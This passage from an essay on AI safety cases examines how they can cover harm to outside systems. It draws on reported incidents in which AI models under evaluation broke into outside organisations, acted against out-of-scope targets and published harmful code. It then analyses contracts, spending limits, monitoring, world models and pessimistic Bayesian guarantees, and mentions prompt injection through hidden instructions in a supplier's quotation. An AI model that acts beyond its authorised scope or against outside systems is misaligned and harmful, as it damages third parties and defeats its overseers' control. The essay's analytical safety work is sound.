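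The maintainer did good work, but that is little evidence that AISI's test was safe. The agent chose the project, so AISI could not have known in advance who would review the code or how carefully. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might also be more persuasive.

One refusal is also too small a sample. With 95% confidence, it shows only that maintainers would refuse at least 5% of such attempts. To establish a refusal rate of at least 98%, the standard for the clerks in the earlier payment example, AISI would need about 150 refusals in a row. Even a fairly high rate might not be enough, because an agent can approach more than one project. If each maintainer refuses nine times in ten, independently of the others, an agent that tries ten projects has a 65% chance of getting its code accepted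 by at least one.

The maintainer caught an attack, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models breached had noticed nothing, and any claim that outsiders catch attacks has to account for both. In the calculation for a failed assumption, an alert outsider can reduce the harm that follows a containment failure but not the probability of that failure.

Some outside precautions deserve more credit. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published harmful code through a public software registry, and the registry's security systems removed it automatically. A developer could estimate how often an automatic system works by testing it repeatedly. But the code was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time, so a safety case that relied on the registry would still have to account for the damage done before removal.

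### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found suspicious transcripts. In its report a week later, it promised more monitoring and "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on". These promises cover contractors, but Anthropic did not specify in the report what a contractor must prove before receiving a model.

On 31 August, Anthropic described further changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The halt directly affected contractors, but it was temporary. An automated summary, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also lists stronger security protocols and organisational changes. None of the measures in the summary is a specific requirement for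 contractors or protection for outside systems.

Anthropic's July report suggests that clearer instructions about which targets were in scope would probably have prevented its models from going online. Such instructions are worth giving, but AISI's instructions named systems that were out of scope, and some agents still acted against outsiders. Technical limits on where a model can connect protect outside systems more reliably, because they don't depend on the model following instructions.

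AISI is adding such limits to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block actions during a test. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. AISI is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans an independent review by METR.

Irregular says it has fixed the known problems, is expanding its manual review of what models do, and plans to recheck fictional names before each run. Woodward criticises Irregular's account for not giving dates, naming the people responsible for the fixes, or providing criteria outsiders could use to verify them. A developer would need that information to use Irregular's improvements in a safety case. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, which would spare each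 developer from negotiating its own.

OpenAI's announcement of 4 August deals with contractors in the most detail. In it, the company promises to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. These are the right subjects, and addressing several of them would help protect outside systems, but the announcement does not yet set any requirements.

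In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case for a training run does not automatically cover a contractor's tests of the resulting model. For it to cover those tests, the developer would have to include the contractor's environment in the scope and show that the environment's isolation works.

Whether a safety case protects outside systems also depends on which outcomes it treats as unacceptable. The harm reported in these incidents fell far short of a catastrophe as Clymer and colleagues define it. A developer could therefore meet their threshold even if its models regularly broke into small companies' systems during tests. To rule out such break-ins, the developer would have to list unauthorised access to any outside system as an unacceptable outcome.

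## How can an argument cover outside actions that nobody has listed?

A list of assumptions can't include an act that nobody thought of. An argument can still cover such an act if it applies to everything an outsider might do, or if somebody will notice the harm and stop the system in time.

### Acts left out and acts overlooked

A factory might use an AI agent to buy parts. The agent reads suppliers' quotations, compares them with the company's price records and sends purchase orders. An analyst considers whether a supplier might take the money and deliver nothing, judges this unlikely because the company has vetted its suppliers, and leaves it out. The analyst can write down the assumption of restraint, which is that suppliers won't cheat the company. Somebody can then estimate how likely the assumption is to fail and how much the company would lose, and check it from time to time.

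Now suppose that a supplier starts selling rubber seals in boxes of 100. The company's records still show the old price of €3 per seal. The agent orders 500, expecting to pay €1,500. The supplier delivers 500 boxes and sends an invoice for €150,000. The supplier has done nothing dishonest. The analyst never thought about units of sale, so the safety case contains no assumption about them, and nobody can estimate how likely such an assumption is to fail.

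The analyst could add a catch-all assumption that no supplier will do anything seriously harmful. This would cover the unlisted actions, but it comes close to assuming what the safety case has to establish. Nobody could check the assumption without already knowing which actions to look for.

### Proving a property for every supplier

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers write a formal specification for a component, called a "contract", that pairs an assumption about the component's environment with a guarantee about the component. According to *Pacti* (2023), a component implements a contract if it satisfies the guarantee when it operates in an environment that meets the assumption. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) makes explicit that this must hold in all such environments. A proof that a component implements its contract therefore covers suppliers and tactics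 that nobody has imagined, as long as the assumption holds.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. In one example, an agent issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorised limit. The paper's software, ContrAgent, turns each contract into a simple machine that checks the agent's calls to other programs before they take effect. The checking uses no AI model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict.

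The factory could assume that its price records are correct and guarantee that no order above €2,000 goes out without a person's approval. The checker looks only at the order, so an order that the agent prices at €5,000 would still wait for approval even if a supplier had flattered the agent or hidden instructions in a quotation.

The order for 500 seals would get through because its recorded total is €1,500. The assumption is false in this case, and under the definition in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), any state that the assumption excludes satisfies the contract automatically. The agent has therefore satisfied its contract despite incurring a bill of €150,000, so the contract offers no protection.

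Xiao and colleagues partly deal with this problem by distinguishing broken assumptions from broken guarantees and blocking the agent in both cases. But the checker must detect the failed assumption, and it can't detect a price change in a catalogue that nobody has opened.

An engineer could add a rule about the order of the agent's actions. *Soteria* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. A similar rule could require the factory's agent to fetch the current catalogue entry before every order. Fetching the entry would have revealed the new price, but an engineer would probably write such a rule only after realising that catalogue entries can change.

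Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that one checking stage is never enough, because some information becomes available only later. They propose checking the agent's plan against its instructions and rules, then checking whether current conditions are ones for which the system has approval, and finally monitoring the action itself. The guarantee from each stage supplies the assumption for the next. If each stage fails at most 1% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most

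1% + 1% + 1% = 3%

even if the failures are related. Somebody still has to justify the 1%, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that estimating such figures from an agent's records is an open problem.

### Limiting what any supplier can do

To calculate a worst-case bound, the analyst assumes the outsider may take any action within a stated set and shows that the damage stays below a limit. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this for the driver in front, who may brake at any rate up to a set maximum. A stylised scenario, such as the nuclear regulator's borehole, tests only one prescribed action.

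For the purchasing agent, the set could include every possible response to an order. The factory gives the agent a bank account that pays no more than €2,000 per order and €20,000 a day. If staff would notice a problem within five working days, the most the factory can pay out before then is

5 × €20,000 = €100,000

This limit applies to fraud, mistakes and changes of unit. The bank would not pay the €150,000 invoice for the seals, although the factory might still have to argue with the supplier about whether it owes the money. The factory could reduce that risk by stating a maximum total on every order.

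With this method, the analyst doesn't have to list what suppliers might do, but does have to list the ways the agent can cause harm. Instructions hidden in a quotation could make the agent email confidential drawings to a stranger, and a spending limit wouldn't prevent that. The factory needs a separate safeguard, such as giving the agent no access to the drawings.

The ways an AI agent could cause harm are often easier to list than the things outsiders might do, because the company using the agent chooses its tools and permissions. But a permitted action can still lead to harm. For example, a factory's agent might order a part that costs €20, and the supplier might deliver a counterfeit that later makes a customer's brakes fail. Limiting the agent's tools and permissions would not prevent this, so the factory would also have to inspect the parts it receives.

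Limits can also block useful actions. A limit of €2,000 would stop the agent from buying a €50,000 replacement for a broken machine. The factory could let a person approve such orders, but its safety case would then have to show that the person checks them properly.

### Looking for reasons the argument is wrong

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, people building a safety case look for defeaters as they work and record what they find. They may show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept the doubt that remains.

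A safety case might include the claim that the agent's orders never cost more than the factory expects. If the analyst asks an experienced buyer how this could be false, the buyer may remember a supplier that changed its units. The analyst can then add a catalogue check so that the safety case can address this overlooked action.

A separate team can also write a risk case, the opposing argument that Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to read. Here, the team would argue that the agent will cause a serious loss. It should write down its doubts before reading the safety case. Otherwise, it may look only at the problems that the original authors considered.

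Two teams that search separately can also roughly estimate how many defeaters they have both missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Say one team finds 20 defeaters and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's list. If it has also found half of all the defeaters, there are 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25 different ones, so about five remain.

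The true number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that all defeaters are equally easy to find. An act that neither team would think of doesn't affect the estimate. A search can therefore find omissions from a list but can't show that the list is complete.

### Suspending approval when an assumption fails

The factory can monitor its assumptions after it starts using the agent, and decide in advance what will suspend its approval:

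| Assumption | What the factory checks | What suspends approval |
|---|---|---|
| Price records are correct | the total on the supplier's confirmation | a difference of more than 5% |
| Payments go to the right supplier | the bank account on each invoice | any unexplained change |
| Suppliers deliver what the factory pays for | goods received against payments | more than €5,000 of goods five days late |

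Suspending approval blocks all of the agent's orders, not just one, until somebody has found out what went wrong, corrected the safety case and approved the agent again.

The first check would catch the boxes if the supplier confirmed the order before sending them, even though nobody had thought about units. It would also catch a currency mix-up or a typing error. A check on results can therefore detect actions that nobody has listed, as long as they affect something the factory measures.

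Some checks come too late to prevent the harm. By the time the factory notices that goods are five days late, the agent may have spent another €100,000. Monitoring therefore works best with a limit on how much damage the agent can do before anyone notices. A check afterwards may be of little use if confidential drawings have leaked.

False alarms can also undermine monitoring. If the factory has 200 suppliers and each has an independent 0.1% chance per day of causing a harmless discrepancy, the chance of at least one is

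1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% a day

The factory would suspend its agent about once every five or six days, and its managers would be tempted to loosen the rules.

A company must also plan for what happens while its agent is suspended. A factory may be able to wait for seals, but a hospital whose agent stops ordering insulin needs somebody else to order it. Bensalem and colleagues suggest restricting the system's plan or handing control to a person when conditions are no longer suitable. The system could also keep working with fewer permitted actions or more frequent checks. For example, the factory might let its agent keep buying from ten long-standing suppliers that the problem doesn't affect.

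### What a world model would have to contain

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods for proving much broader claims about AI systems. Each method has three components. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

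The proposed guarantee would not depend on testers finding the right attack, but it requires a world model that includes every possible future effect relevant to the specification. For example, if the specification limits what the factory spends, the model must allow for a supplier that changes its units.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person in the world model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all, so the model doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. The proof gives a worst-case bound over those behaviours and doesn't cover a person who does something outside the set.

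How much engineers have to model depends on the claim they want to prove. The rule that the agent never emails a drawing concerns only what the agent sends, so engineers might prove it without modelling suppliers. They would need to model suppliers, factories and customers to prove that no part the agent buys will ever injure a customer. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that designers can't model social behaviour as rigorously as they can model sensors.

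Small errors in the model also add up. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each order has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that 1,000 orders are all free of errors is only about 37%. To raise that to 99.9%, the chance of error per order would have to be about one in a million. The factory would need very strong evidence about its suppliers to support such a figure.

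### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

An AI system could use many theories of the world instead of one, and be cautious when they disagree. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could limit the probability of harm. The system gives each theory a starting weight and updates the weights as evidence arrives. Before each action, it estimates the probability of harm under the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

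To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing agent has three theories about a new supplier:

| Theory | Current weight | Chance that an order causes a serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is reliable | 70% | 0.1% |
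| The supplier is careless | 25% | 2% |
| The supplier is fraudulent | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average chance of a loss is about 3.6%. If the factory accepts risks of up to 5%, an agent that used the average would place the order. With α = 0.04, the system keeps all three theories, puts the risk at 60% and refuses. With α = 0.1, it drops the theory of fraud, puts the risk at 2% and places the order.

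Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the system's estimate, provided that

α < δ × (starting weight of the true theory)

If the supplier is fraudulent and that theory started with a weight of 5%, the factory needs α below 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to be 99% confident in the bound. With α that low, the system has to account for very unlikely theories, so it may refuse many harmless orders.

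This trade-off appeared in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game "exploded" if a reward was too high. With a low α, the agent rarely caused an explosion but rejected almost every option. With α close to 1, it often caused explosions. The correct theory was always among the candidates, so the results don't show what happens when it is missing.

The guarantee fails if the true theory has a starting weight of zero, because no positive α then meets the condition. For example, none of the purchasing agent's three theories allows for a change of units. Years of correct deliveries could bring the weight of "reliable" close to 100%, and the agent would confidently order the 500 boxes.

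### Can the guarantee survive without a complete theory?

Bengio and colleagues suggested that future work might use theories that explain only part of the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a mathematical framework with a similar aim. In it, a theory gives a set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single one. The actual distribution can be a different member of that set each time, and can depend on what the agent has already done. The theory is true as long as the actual distribution is always in the set.

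For instance, a theory might put the chance that one supplier delivers on time anywhere between 70% and 95%, and the chance for another between 80% and 85%. The theory doesn't have to explain why either supplier might be late. An agent that judges each supplier by its worst case would choose the second, because 80% is better than 70%.

This makes it easier to include a true theory. The claim that an order costs the factory between €0 and €2,000 may be true simply because the bank won't pay more. The agent can then rely on it without knowing anything about boxes or fraud.

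Appel and Kosoy show that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as if it had known the true theory from the start and planned for the worst case. For some problems, its total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 would multiply the total shortfall by about 10, so the average per decision would fall to about a tenth of what it was. But the result limits only the total, so one of the first decisions could still be disastrous.

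Their method also isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient method for one special case, but shows that several small generalisations are NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve them and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper also explains that complete theories are unrealistic when other agents are involved, because a learner would have to be able to represent everything in its environment, and it can't if the environment contains agents as capable as itself. A supplier's AI negotiator could be one such agent.

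*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead proposes an agent that gives some weight to every conceivable environment. The agent can then never rule out that something new will lead to the worst possible outcome, so it has reason to be cautious and defer to a human mentor. No computer can consider all these environments exactly, so a real system would have to approximate them. The agent might also fail to recognise that a situation is new. For example, an order for 500 seals looks the same as last month's, even though the supplier now sells them by the box.

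*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses another danger, that training might produce an AI system that misjudges harm in a coordinated way. The paper's guarantee is relative to what a system should believe given its data and starting assumptions, not to the true state of the world. The paper leaves open whether the data reveal the relevant hazards, and it excludes deliberate misuse and prompt injection, in which an outsider slips instructions into material the system reads. The guarantee would therefore not cover the quotation with hidden instructions.

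### The case against relying on such arguments

Some researchers doubt that anyone can prove a system safe in a world full of people. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that assurance requires an accurate model of the world, but that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by machine learning. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), even accurate predictions would not be enough, because a system that predicts well may still plan badly, remember something wrongly or fail to carry out its plan.

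Researchers who favour formal guarantees also acknowledge that much work remains. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes verifiable world models as hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that agents learn from experience and engineers can formally check, but presents this as a vision for future research.

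Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would have to understand the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second reply is less convincing for harm caused by outsiders, because the purchasing agent could lose €150,000 without any complicated plan if a supplier did something the agent didn't expect.

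The best reply in defence of world models is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, depends on the suppliers in the test behaving like real ones. But making an assumption explicit helps only if somebody questions it, and the people who write a safety case may not want to.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they used the safety case to document that belief instead of testing it.

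*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the same concern about AI, that asking researchers to argue for safety may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. It also quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they help researchers think more clearly. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger may depend on who reads the argument and what they gain by finding a mistake.

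A clerk at the factory who reads in the safety case that the price records are assumed to be correct can point out that nobody has updated them for months. The clerk couldn't do this if the company left the assumption unwritten or showed the safety case only to the managers who wanted to start using the agent.
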